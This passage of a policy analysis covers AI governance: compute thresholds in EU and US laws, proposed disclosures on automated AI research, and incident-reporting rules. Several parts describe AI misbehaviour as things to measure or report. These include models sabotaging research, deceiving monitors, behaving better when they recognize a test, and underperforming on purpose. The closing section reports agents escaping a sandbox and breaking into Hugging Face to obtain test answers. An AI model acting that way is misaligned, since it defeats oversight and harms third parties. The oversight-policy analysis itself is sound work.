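The FRONTIER Act has no such fraction. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts the original training run and later modifications. If a start-up downloads a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and fine-tunes it for a day, the bill doesn't make clear whether the original developer's compute counts toward the start-up's total. If it does, very small firms become frontier developers, although the bill's financial tests would spare them the heavier duties. If it doesn't, one company could train a model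 with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and sell it to another that adds 5 × 10^25, and neither would be a frontier developer.

### How many models are over the line?

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10^25 FLOP in a list that runs to mid-2025, and another 22 that it could not rule out. Only two had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26, an estimate that Epoch labels speculative. The numbers have risen quickly since. Epoch separately projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

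Outsiders can't count training compute precisely, because many developers don't disclose which chips or how much data they used. Epoch gives no figure for eight of the 33 models, and for several others it estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B, for example, was trained with 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP, but the estimate from its test scores was 1.5 × 10^25, which would put it above the EU's 10^25 threshold.

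Even rough counts show how quickly a fixed threshold becomes outdated. In 2025, Erben and colleagues recommended a threshold of 10^26 for the EU, aiming to select the 10 to 20 most advanced models. If Epoch's projection is right, more than 20 models will exceed it by the start of 2027.

The EU has been slow to respond. An internal note in February listed a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year, according to *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026). In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one.

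Whether a threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. Training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024, so a threshold meant to follow the largest runs would have to rise at about that rate. A threshold meant to follow a fixed level of ability would have to fall as algorithms improve. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* cites a doubling of algorithmic efficiency every nine months, which would mean lowering the threshold by about 60 percent a year.

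The EU's law defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so it follows the largest training runs. The FRONTIER Act uses a fixed level of harm, defining catastrophic risk as a material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon doesn't become harmless when better models appear, although defenses may improve. This is a reason to lower the bill's threshold over time. The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, but could only raise it, and lowering it would require Congress to act.

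California has left the question to its legislature. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to assess the definition of a frontier model by January 1, 2027.

### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, an AI researcher then at the company Cohere, argued against compute thresholds altogether in a 2024 paper, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*. Erben and colleagues summarize five of her objections and answer each one.

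Her main objection is that compute is an increasingly unreliable guide to ability, because small models often outperform larger ones. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn give the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models trained on over six times as much text. Erben and colleagues accept the point but reply that the Commission can designate a dangerous model even if it falls below the threshold. That is a good answer for the EU, but the definitions in SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act don't allow such designations.

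Hooker also calls the figures arbitrary, with no clear scientific justification for either 10^25 or 10^26. American rules aren't consistent with each other. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn note that a Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI companies bans certain deals at 10^25 FLOP and requires notice of others at 10^23. Erben and colleagues largely concede this objection and suggest tying the threshold to the largest runs, for instance by setting it at a tenth of the largest known run. In mid-2025 that run was Grok-3's, which would have put the threshold at 4.6 × 10^25. Six of the 25 models with numerical estimates on Epoch's list would have exceeded it. But developers couldn't plan around a changing threshold, and the leading companies could shift it by choosing what to disclose.

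Hooker complained that the rules didn't say how to handle technical complications such as low-precision arithmetic. The Commission has since answered much of this by telling developers to count every floating-point operation equally, whatever its precision. Some experimental networks replace most multiplications with additions, which use far less energy. Erben and colleagues suggest that the 6 in the formula could then fall as low as 0.16, which would cut the example model's count from 9 × 10^25 to 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP. They derived 0.16 from energy use rather than a count of operations, so the size of the effect is doubtful. The American texts cover such designs better because they also count integer operations.

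Another objection is that a count of training compute ignores better data and methods. In one 2023 experiment that Erben and colleagues cite, a small model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 45 to 68 percent after extra training that took about 2 percent of the original compute. They reply that regulators can adjust the threshold to reflect such gains. This is their weakest answer, because they say elsewhere that a lower threshold would cover many older models and should be a last resort.

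Hooker warned that fixed thresholds quickly go out of date. Erben and colleagues propose that a permanent expert body continuously review the threshold. The EU's experience in 2026 suggests that reviewing a threshold is easier than changing it.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn also worry that developers might stop training at the threshold to avoid regulation and release worse models as a result. A company that had planned a run of 1.01 × 10^26 FLOP would lose almost nothing by stopping just short of the threshold, but one that had planned 5 × 10^26 would have to give up four-fifths of its compute, which is a lot to sacrifice to avoid paperwork.

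Hooker is right that compute measures danger poorly, but test scores, an obvious alternative, are available only after training, and a developer can make a model underperform on purpose. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* and the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which an expert group wrote in 2025 at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, both conclude that compute works best as a first filter, combined with other measures. Newsom vetoed a California bill in 2024, warning that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as larger ones, but a year later he signed SB 53, which sets a threshold of 10^26 operations.

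### Compute spent on using a model

A developer can also make a finished model perform better by using more compute each time it runs. The model can reason at length before it answers, or produce many answers and pick the best. None of this compute counts toward the thresholds. The example model needs about 10^12 FLOP per token when it runs. If the company runs it on all 50,000 chips at the same 40 percent utilization, it will use as much compute in about 52 days as it did to train the model.

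Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while total compute capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to run a model because they expect customers to decide how much to use, which would make a rule for developers the wrong place to count it. That reasoning doesn't hold for internal use, where the developer and the user are the same company. A laboratory could run thousands of copies of a model on its own research for months without adding anything to the model's total. If it then trained the model on the results, the EU's rule on synthetic data would require it to count the compute that produced them.

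### Adding revenue and spending

The FRONTIER Act also sets financial tests. A "large" developer would need more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over 36 months. For a "very large" developer, those thresholds rise to more than $5 billion and at least $10 billion. Companies would have to include their affiliates in these figures and recalculate them on the first day of every month.

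The spending test covers much of what the compute count leaves out. The U.S. House of Representatives text includes the cost of developing, training, modifying, securing and evaluating AI, so failed experiments and safety tests count, however the company treats them in its accounts. The spending threshold is also much harder to reach than the compute threshold. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate of about $7 million for the compute in a run of 10^25 FLOP. At that price, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $70 million, and a company would need about 14 such runs to reach $1 billion. Staff and experiments cost a great deal more, but a company could still train a frontier model without entering the large tier.

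Spending is harder to measure than compute. Erben and colleagues point out that there is no standard for which costs belong to a model, and the bill does not specify how to divide shared costs. A company that uses the same chips to train models at night and serve customers by day would have to decide how much of the chips' price is "attributable" to development. That decision could determine whether the company crosses the billion-dollar threshold and has to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor.

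The financial tests also apply only to companies that have already passed 10^26 FLOP, so they can only narrow the list of covered developers. A company that spent $10 billion on efficient methods but kept every model below 10^26 FLOP would have none of the bill's duties for frontier developers.

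## What would developers report about AI that does AI research?

No law in force in the United States or the EU requires a developer to disclose how much of its research is done by AI. California already receives periodic reports on developers' internal use of AI, and New York will from 2027, but those reports are about risk. One bill in Congress would let federal officials request figures on AI research automation, and several research groups have proposed which figures developers should report. Most of the proposed measures are informative, but no single one is enough to show a regulator whether AI is speeding up the development of its successors.

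### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of how they have assessed catastrophic risk from internal use. Their published frameworks must also explain how they manage that risk, including the chance that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. New York's RAISE Act imposes almost the same two duties and makes the quarterly summaries confidential, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

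A state can learn from such a summary whether a company thinks its internal use of AI could lead to a catastrophe. But if AI does 20 percent of the research at one company and 90 percent at another, the two could file nearly identical summaries as long as both conclude that the risk is low. A careful risk assessment might well mention how much of the research AI does, but neither law requires it. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, reached the same conclusion in an August 2026 report on automated AI research.

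The EU's Code of Practice comes closest to requiring reports on AI that does AI research. Under its Measure 7.1, a developer's report on a model must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, "including its use in the development, oversight, and/or evaluation of models". A company that has signed the Code therefore has to tell the AI Office if its model writes training code or grades other models. Measure 7.1 doesn't explicitly require companies to report how much of this work the model does, how often people check it or whether development has become faster.

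### The bills in Congress

The first bill aimed specifically at AI research automation followed Pacing the Frontier, a July 2026 statement by employees of AI companies. The statement's 1,324 signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Dario Amodei and Jack Clark of Anthropic (Willison, 2026). They asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026), but did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

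IFP finds three claims in the statement: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be dangerous, and that governments should prepare to control the pace. It thinks that the first claim has some empirical support and that the other two rest more on qualitative arguments. The companies themselves hold much of the evidence on the first claim.

Whitesides's Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, introduced the following month, would give federal evaluators a way to ask for that evidence. Under the bill's testing agreements with developers, NIST's director could request information on how far AI had helped to develop the model that NIST was evaluating. The U.S. House of Representatives text gives three examples:

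- a metric of this use that the developer already keeps in the ordinary course of business
- an estimate of how much of the use took place without human review
- the method behind the estimate

The director could ask for other information, but only about the model under evaluation. This clause would not cover a project in which a company used AI heavily but had not yet produced a model for NIST to test. The bill doesn't define "human review", so one company could count a quick glance as review while another counted only a line-by-line reading. It also sets no deadline for answers.

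NIST would have more than the company's figures to rely on, because each evaluation would have to test whether the model could do AI research by itself. NIST would also have to track trends in that ability. The office of Rep. Pat Harrigan, the bill's Republican co-sponsor, stressed in *Congressman Pat Harrigan Co-Leads Bipartisan Bill to Track Self-Improving AI* (2026) that participation would stay voluntary and companies would face no new mandates, which may help the bill pass.

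The July text of the FRONTIER Act would require confidential risk summaries every three months, but these would be less relevant. They would essentially repeat California's duty at the federal level, with the same gap.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes two newer proposals that go further than reporting. Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, would let CAISI require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow, or how much they put into developing them, and to maintain set levels of human oversight. CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research, although most of the draft's provisions would take effect only after 18 months. To enforce any such limit, CAISI would need a metric that companies could not easily reinterpret. Hashim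 and colleagues also report that Trahan has revised the FRONTIER Act, which, unlike the July version, would now leave stronger state laws in place.

### Why the share of work is not the speed

The obvious figure to ask for is the share of research that AI does. This share limits how much AI can speed up a project. Suppose a project used to take 100 days, and AI takes over the work that filled 80 of them. If AI does that work ten times faster, it takes 8 days. The rest still takes 20, so the project takes 28 days and goes about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it could go at most five times faster.

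If AI does a share *p* of the work *s* times faster, and the steps follow one another, the formula is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

| Share of work done by AI | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 |

When AI does a small share of the research, its speed hardly affects the pace of the whole project, but near 100 percent, a small change in the share can have a large effect. If AI is 100 times faster than people, going from 99 to 100 percent doubles the project's speed, but a regulator who saw only the share would notice a change of one percentage point. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company that has automated almost everything except setting the direction of research. Progress might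 remain slow until AI takes over that task, then accelerate sharply while most of the metrics barely move.

The formula is a simplification. Many copies of a model can work at the same time, which could shorten a project further. But a company might not have enough chips to run all the experiments its models propose. Researchers disagree about which effect will be larger. Chan and colleagues cite some who think better software alone could lead to ever faster progress and others who think automating AI research would probably not accelerate it. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* describes a similar split over today's tools, which some observers see as the start of a feedback loop and others as something more mundane.

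The early evidence is mixed too. IFP reports that Anthropic's own tests showed its Mythos models on a new, steeper trend of improvement, but Epoch AI's independent tests showed no speed-up in capability growth as of August 2026.

### Tests, surveys and efficiency

Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, which they expect to be most useful in combination. The easiest to obtain is a model's score on tests of research skills, such as replicating published papers or choosing which idea to try. Rising scores are an early sign that AI could take over such work. But test tasks usually have clear goals and quick feedback, which real research often lacks, and the answers may have leaked into the training data. A test also stops being useful once the best models approach the maximum score. Charnock and colleagues want developers to report results on two tests, RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, but acknowledge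 that the most capable models may already be close to the maximum scores.

A controlled experiment can give the same tasks to people, to AI and to people working with AI. If AI alone does best, there is more room for automation. If the mixed teams do best, people still add something, though not necessarily as supervisors, because they and the AI may have split the work. The results depend on how skilled the people are and which tasks the researchers choose, so they are hard to compare from year to year. Recruiting skilled engineers also makes this one of the more expensive measures.

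Staff surveys are much cheaper. A company can ask its researchers how many hours AI saves them each week, or whether a model could replace a newly hired junior researcher. It can also compare teams, because safety work may fall behind if AI helps capabilities researchers far more than safety researchers. But the answers are subjective, and employees may overrate a tool while it is new and underrate it once they are used to it. A survey can also miss tasks that AI has fully automated, because researchers may stop thinking of them as part of their job.

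Gains in compute efficiency are closer to a measure of speed. A developer picks a test score and works out how much less compute it needs to reach that score than it did a year ago. If the compute needed falls from 10^25 to 5 × 10^24 FLOP, efficiency has doubled. If AI is producing better training methods faster than people did, efficiency should improve unusually quickly and keep doing so.

Better data or larger training runs can also raise efficiency, so a jump in efficiency doesn't prove that AI caused it. Some improvements help more in larger runs. In one comparison that Chan and colleagues cite, a newer model design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Efficiency gains also don't show whether the best achievable performance is rising, since developers may need less compute to reach an old score while the top score stays the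 same.

### Time, staff, chips and money

Other measures track what a company puts into research. Software could record how researchers divide their time between tasks such as writing code and reviewing code that AI wrote. A large shift toward reviewing would be strong evidence of automation in practice. But the software can't record the thinking researchers do away from the screen, or distinguish a demanding hour of review from an easy one. A change of company strategy could also change how researchers spend their time without any change in automation. Employees may object to the tracking.

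Headcount is easier to collect, and outsiders can estimate it from sites such as LinkedIn. A company that needs fewer researchers for the same output has probably automated some of their work. But a growing headcount doesn't rule out automation. While some tasks still need people, AI can make each researcher more valuable, so a company might hire more of them until shortly before it needs hardly any. Chan and colleagues also suggest tracking the gap between the most and least productive researchers, which may widen if some people use AI much better than others. Companies would have to estimate productivity from measures such as salaries or compute budgets, which are poor guides to who had the important idea.

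How a company divides its compute may be more revealing. If a growing share goes to running models for its own staff rather than for customers, AI is probably doing more of the research. Developers already track compute closely to control costs. But the internal share could also rise because customers bought less, or fall because a more efficient model did the same research on fewer chips.

IFP would also compare the compute used for experiments designed by AI and by people. This is a better measure of who chooses the research, but companies would need a common rule for classifying experiments that AI proposes and a person edits.

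Chan and colleagues also propose the capital share, which is the percentage of research spending that goes to compute. It should rise as AI replaces paid staff. A company that spends $6 billion on compute for research and $2 billion on other research costs has a capital share of 75 percent. If it doubles its compute spending to train a larger model and automates nothing, the share rises to about 86 percent. A regulator would also need the breakdown of compute to avoid mistaking this increase for automation.

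### How closely people supervise the work

AI research automation also affects how well people understand and control what a laboratory is doing. Several proposed measures therefore deal with supervision.

A permission list states what AI systems may do with and without human approval, such as changing production code or starting a training run. It is a quick guide to how far a company trusts its models, but it records policy rather than practice. Managers may grant exceptions freely or approve requests without reading them.

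Companies could survey the people responsible for each major decision, such as launching a training run or moving compute between teams. They could ask whether AI supplied the options, or whether staff adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. Chan and colleagues warn that researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. A high rate of reliance on AI also doesn't show whether the decisions were good.

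Charnock and colleagues ask how human experts review changes to the systems that train a developer's frontier models, and what proportion of the changes they review. The proportion would show whether people still look at the code that shapes the next model, but it can stay at 100 percent even as the reviews become too brief to be useful. If 100 reviewers each have six hours a day and AI and staff together produce 1,000 changes a day, each change can get 36 minutes of review. If AI raises the number to 10,000, each change gets less than four minutes, and the company can still report that experts review every change.

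Companies could test whether review works by counting the faults it misses. Chan and colleagues propose that companies randomly sample AI-generated work and record any faults, how serious they were, when they were found and what review the work had received. If faults become more common under the same level of review, the company needs more supervision. But the count includes only faults that someone eventually finds, and checks designed for human mistakes may miss the kind that AI makes. Companies may also disagree about what counts as a fault, particularly in a research paper.

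A company can test its defenses by telling a model to sabotage an experiment or hide a weakness in code, then measuring how often its monitoring catches the attempt. A high detection rate is reassuring, but it doesn't show whether models would attempt sabotage without instructions, or whether the monitoring would work as well outside the test environment. To estimate how likely models are to act this way uninstructed, companies can test for misaligned behavior, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend. But the most advanced models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and may behave better during the tests.

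Companies could also periodically report the number of real cases in which a model tried to undermine their research, including failed attempts. An increase may mean that models have become less trustworthy or that the company has improved its monitoring, and a low number may mean that models have become better at hiding their attempts. When such a case would have to be reported as an incident is a separate question.

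### What to put in a periodic report

Charnock and colleagues propose four groups of disclosures about models that do sensitive work inside a company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if the public can also use those models.

- **Capabilities.** The developer would explain how its internal models relate to its public ones and where they are ahead. A shared origin suggests similar safety training, but later training can change a model's behavior.
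- **Usage.** The report would list the tasks the models do and say whether they usually run for seconds, minutes, hours or days without a person steering them. Duration is a rough guide to autonomy, since a model can do more damage in five minutes with access to production systems than in a day of summarizing papers.
- **Safety mitigations.** The developer would describe its monitoring and how it has tried to defeat it. A failed attack shows only that this particular attack didn't work.
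- **Governance.** The report would cover forbidden uses, who has access and what the company plans to do if a model behaves worryingly. Written rules don't show whether staff follow them, and companies may excuse weak rules by pointing to a competitor with weaker ones.

Charnock and colleagues recognize that companies won't want to answer everything, so they pick four priorities: which worrying behaviors a developer monitors and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from public ones, what safeguards it has, and what proportion of changes to its training systems are reviewed by experts. Only the last would be reported as a number. A regulator would learn a good deal about safety practices from these answers, but very little about the pace of research.

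IFP's list is broader and aims to help outsiders understand where AI is heading as well as what each company does. It has five categories:

| Category | What it would show | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| General capabilities and the science of AI | Which methods drive progress, and how much more ability extra resources buy | Faster progress may come from more chips |
| Abilities relevant to AI research | Which research tasks a model could do | A company may not use the model for them |
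| The company's automation activities | Tasks given to AI, changes in staffing, uses of compute, the gap between internal and public models | Companies may classify the same work differently |
| Risk management and incidents | Safeguards, and failures that the company noticed | Plans may not match practice, and some failures go unnoticed |
| Model behavior specifications | The values and rules a developer wants its models to follow | Models may not follow them |

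The third category includes a breakdown of progress in "effective compute", a measure that combines the compute a developer uses with gains from better methods and data. If most of a company's progress came from buying chips, automated AI research would probably explain little of it. Better methods could come from people or AI, so a regulator would also need evidence about who developed them.

The proposals also differ on when to report. Charnock and colleagues want a report every 90 days, or sooner if a developer's internal use changes significantly. April 2026 guidance from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests that a developer update its report when a change undermines its safety case, the argument and evidence that its internal use is safe enough. A major increase in ability would require a full report, while a quarter with little change would need only a short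 confirmation. This saves work but lets the developer judge whether its own safety case still holds. Charnock and colleagues would therefore require it to report new sensitive uses even if it thought the old safety case covered them.

A separate periodic report would cover more than a section in the document a company publishes with each new model, because a laboratory can use AI for months on research that doesn't lead to a release. But frequent changes could produce so many updates that companies rush them.

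### What laboratories already publish

Some companies have begun to publish figures voluntarily. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) lists disclosures by Anthropic on staff productivity, AI's role in development, the resources it uses and the company's ability to oversee and interrupt its research agents. OpenAI has published similar information, including the speed of its experiments and how often AI agents succeed or need help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company has proposed a threshold for any metric at which it would limit its use of AI. Chan and colleagues don't offer a clear threshold either, so even a regulator with perfect figures would still have to decide how much automation to allow.

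Anthropic's best-known figure comes from a survey in which its staff estimated, on average, that they were four times as productive with Mythos Preview, an advanced model the company first used internally. Charnock and colleagues cite this estimate as evidence that companies can publish useful summaries of their progress without revealing details of how they divide their compute. The figure doesn't mean that Anthropic's research went four times faster. If a 100-day project were split evenly between researchers' own work and waiting for experiments, making the researchers four times faster would cut it to 62.5 days, a speed-up of 1.6. The staff may also have overestimated or underestimated how much more productive they were.

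Google DeepMind's figures from October 2026 distinguish more clearly between how much work AI does and how much it speeds up research. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reported that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 percent of code changes, and the laboratory saw no significant speed-up in its AI progress. Yet The News International reported that the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview published on November 29. The situation may have changed between the two statements, or the statements may use different definitions. Outsiders can't tell which, because the company chose what to measure and when to publish it.

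Companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much of their AI research is automated. A high figure can impress customers and potential recruits, but Chan and colleagues warn that a company might understate it for fear of government intervention. Checking the figures is a separate and difficult problem.

### Should the law require these figures?

IFP wants companies to publish most of this information but opposes legal mandates for metrics on AI capabilities and research automation. It wants Congress to require transparency about risk management, incidents and model behavior specifications, and to protect whistleblowers. It may oppose the other mandates because of its general criteria for early AI policy, which are that a measure should impose little burden if the feared risks never appear and shouldn't create a regulatory system that is likely to be misused.

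A mandate could also lock in poor definitions if the law fixed them now, because companies don't yet agree on what counts as an AI-designed experiment or a reviewed change, and Chan and colleagues expect any set of metrics to need updating. But this objection is mainly an argument for letting a regulator revise the list. Voluntary publication has a serious weakness too, since the companies with the most worrying figures have the most reason to keep them private. IFP itself says the public interest in these activities is extraordinary and outweighs commercial concerns, which is hard to reconcile with leaving disclosure to the companies.

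*Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), proposes mandatory quarterly reports on AI research automation. The reports would center on metrics that an auditor could check and would cover the state of human oversight. Companies would have to report material changes within four business days. The rules would apply to developers that had trained, or begun to train, a model with at least 10^26 FLOP and had spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. In October, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on an ARI framework for such disclosures.

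ARI wants the government to set minimum safety standards and revise them on a fixed cycle. Its main argument for regular reporting is that if AI sped up research enough, the standards could be out of date long before the next revision, and only the laboratories would know. Regular filings would give the government a chance to notice. The same argument applies to any of the bills that depend on periodic rules or tests.

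At least one frontier developer supports a government role. Its June 2026 blueprint for federal law proposed strengthening CAISI and having it measure recursive self-improvement, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). CAISI could do this by testing models itself, which would reveal less about a company's business than regular reports on its staff and chips.

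Companies' concern about trade secrets is reasonable for some measures. A competitor could learn from a detailed breakdown of compute that a company has started a major training run, or which line of research it considers most promising. Chan and colleagues rate both compute use and AI's role in major decisions as highly sensitive, and note that many leading developers stopped publishing their training compute in 2024. IFP replies that leading US and Chinese companies probably already know most of the general technical facts it wants published. It would make exceptions for new breakthroughs and let companies give particularly sensitive information only to the US government.

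Publication could also intensify the race between companies. Charnock and colleagues worry that if one developer moved much more of its compute into internal research, its rivals might feel forced to follow. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the underlying problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the July incident that the industry might have to pace AI development, but a company that slows down alone risks falling behind. Reliable figures could help or do harm, depending on whether they showed that rivals were slowing down too.

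Confidential filing would avoid much of this. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting, and suggest starting with AI's role in major decisions, attempts by AI to undermine research, how compute is divided, and the capital share. Under ARI's plan, each company would file confidentially with the government, which would publish only a combined report once a year. Charnock and colleagues prefer a general public report alongside a detailed private one, with a short delay before some facts become public.

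Combined figures protect developers less well when only a few developers report. If the government publishes the average for five developers, each can use its own figure to work out the average of the other four. With two developers, each could work out the other's exact figure. The government could publish ranges or wait longer before publishing, but the figures would then be less useful to outside researchers who might spot a mistake.

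Even if reports are confidential, companies have a reason to avoid uncovering bad news, because the regulator will see it. Charnock and colleagues note that pressure to publish can discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely, and confidential reporting could have a milder version of the same effect. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act is vulnerable to this problem because one of its examples of what to report is a metric that the developer already keeps. A company that stopped keeping the metric would have less to hand over, although NIST could still ask it for an estimate. A short list of compulsory metrics would prevent this. A regulator could start with the capital share and the division of compute, which companies can mostly calculate from records they already need for their budgets.

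## Which signs of self-improvement would have to be reported, and how quickly?

No law in force in the United States or the EU requires a developer to report within days that its model has become able to speed up AI research. Rep. Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act, the House bill from June 2026, would require such a report within seven days. State laws and the EU's Code of Practice set deadlines of 24 hours to 15 days, but nearly all the events they cover involve harm or an attack that has already happened.

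### The trigger in the AI Incident Reporting Act

The U.S. House of Representatives text lists six kinds of reportable activity: attempts by a model to escape human control; theft of model weights; dangerous abilities in hacking, in AI research and in weapons development; and near misses in any of these areas. The Commerce Secretary could add others.

The item on AI research applies when there is evidence that a model, "when unprompted, has demonstrated the ability to materially accelerate or automate" the development of advanced AI. The developer must also know or reasonably believe that this could have serious implications for national security or public safety. IFP, which thinks the bill would be effective, leaves out this second condition when it quotes the trigger, so the duty looks wider than it is.

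The word "unprompted" narrows the duty much more. Engineers normally instruct a model to speed up a training program or test an idea. If a model doubled a laboratory's pace entirely by following instructions, the developer could argue that it had nothing to report. The bill doesn't settle the word's meaning, so Commerce might instead take it to mean that nobody had told the model to work on AI research in particular. The duty would then cover an agent that rewrote the training software because someone had asked it to finish a slow job.

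Other parts of the wording are broad. The list of research activities includes evaluating AI systems as well as building them, and a model qualifies if it can automate any one of these activities. Companies already use models to grade other models, so only the word "unprompted" and the condition about serious implications would exempt that routine work from reporting.

The seven days would start when the developer knows or reasonably believes that the activity has occurred. Commerce could shorten this period, and would have to do so when there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, though the bill doesn't say by how much. The first report could be incomplete, but the developer would have to add to it as it learned more.

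Commerce would then have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs, within 48 hours if the report presented an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm and within 30 days otherwise. Rep. Moran's office says the 48-hour deadline would always apply to evidence that a model can improve itself autonomously, but the bill contains no such rule. If a developer recognized the ability on June 1 and reported it on June 8, Commerce would have to inform Congress by June 10 in an urgent case and by July 8 otherwise.

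Commerce would also decide which models the duty covers. Within 180 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to set "capability or other thresholds" after consulting developers, academics and security experts, giving particular weight to whether a model can do the things on the list. That is manageable for models already on sale, but the government may not know what an internal model can do until the developer reports it, and the developer has no duty to report until the model is covered. Commerce could largely avoid this problem by covering every model above a certain test score or amount of compute, a rule companies could apply themselves, instead of keeping a list of named models that would always be out of date.

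### What counts as an incident elsewhere

California, New York and Illinois share a definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives four kinds:

- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their modification or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same 50-person and $1 billion thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act
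- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk and outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior

Only the deception category can apply before anyone suffers harm. If a thief copied the weights of a company's most capable model, the company would not have to file an incident report with California unless someone was hurt as a result. Legislators narrowed the definition deliberately, and an analysis from the California Legislature lists an amendment that limited certain categories to incidents that "actually result in harm".

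The FRONTIER Act keeps the four categories but removes the injury requirement from theft and loss of control. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident by its consequences, such as a death or serious damage to property. The Code of Practice adds reporting deadlines for developers of systemic-risk models, including deadlines for serious cybersecurity breaches. According to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a briefing by the law firm act legal, the European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

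| Text and status | Reportable event | Must harm have occurred? | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Yes, except for deception | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Same four | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk |
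| Illinois SB 315 (enacted) | Same four | Yes, except for deception | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | Yes | 2 days |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of weights | A breach, but no injury | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Death | Yes | 10 days |
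| EU Code of Practice (voluntary) | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | Yes | 15 days |
| FRONTIER Act (House bill) | Same four, with wider definitions of theft and loss of control | Only for catastrophic harm | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk |
| AI Incident Reporting Act (House bill) | Escape from control, theft, dangerous abilities, near misses | No | 7 days; sooner if there is an imminent or ongoing risk |

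The Illinois law takes effect at the start of 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says incident reporting under the law starts only on January 1, 2028.

When a reporting deadline starts can matter as much as how long it is. California's 15 days begin when a developer discovers an incident, so a company still investigating whether its model deceived it could say it hasn't discovered one yet. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, the 72 hours begin once the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred. The FRONTIER Act takes the same approach.

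### The July 2026 incident

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Arnold and Llerena (2026) in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards turned off and the models confined to an environment without internet access. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more powerful unreleased model got out and broke into Hugging Face's systems to obtain the answers to the test, apparently without being told to. Hugging Face stopped the attack by itself, days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

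IFP says that neither California's law nor New York's would have required OpenAI to disclose the incident. That is true of New York's law, which wasn't in force in July. But the two laws define a critical safety incident in the same words, and whether that definition covers the attack is less clear than IFP suggests.

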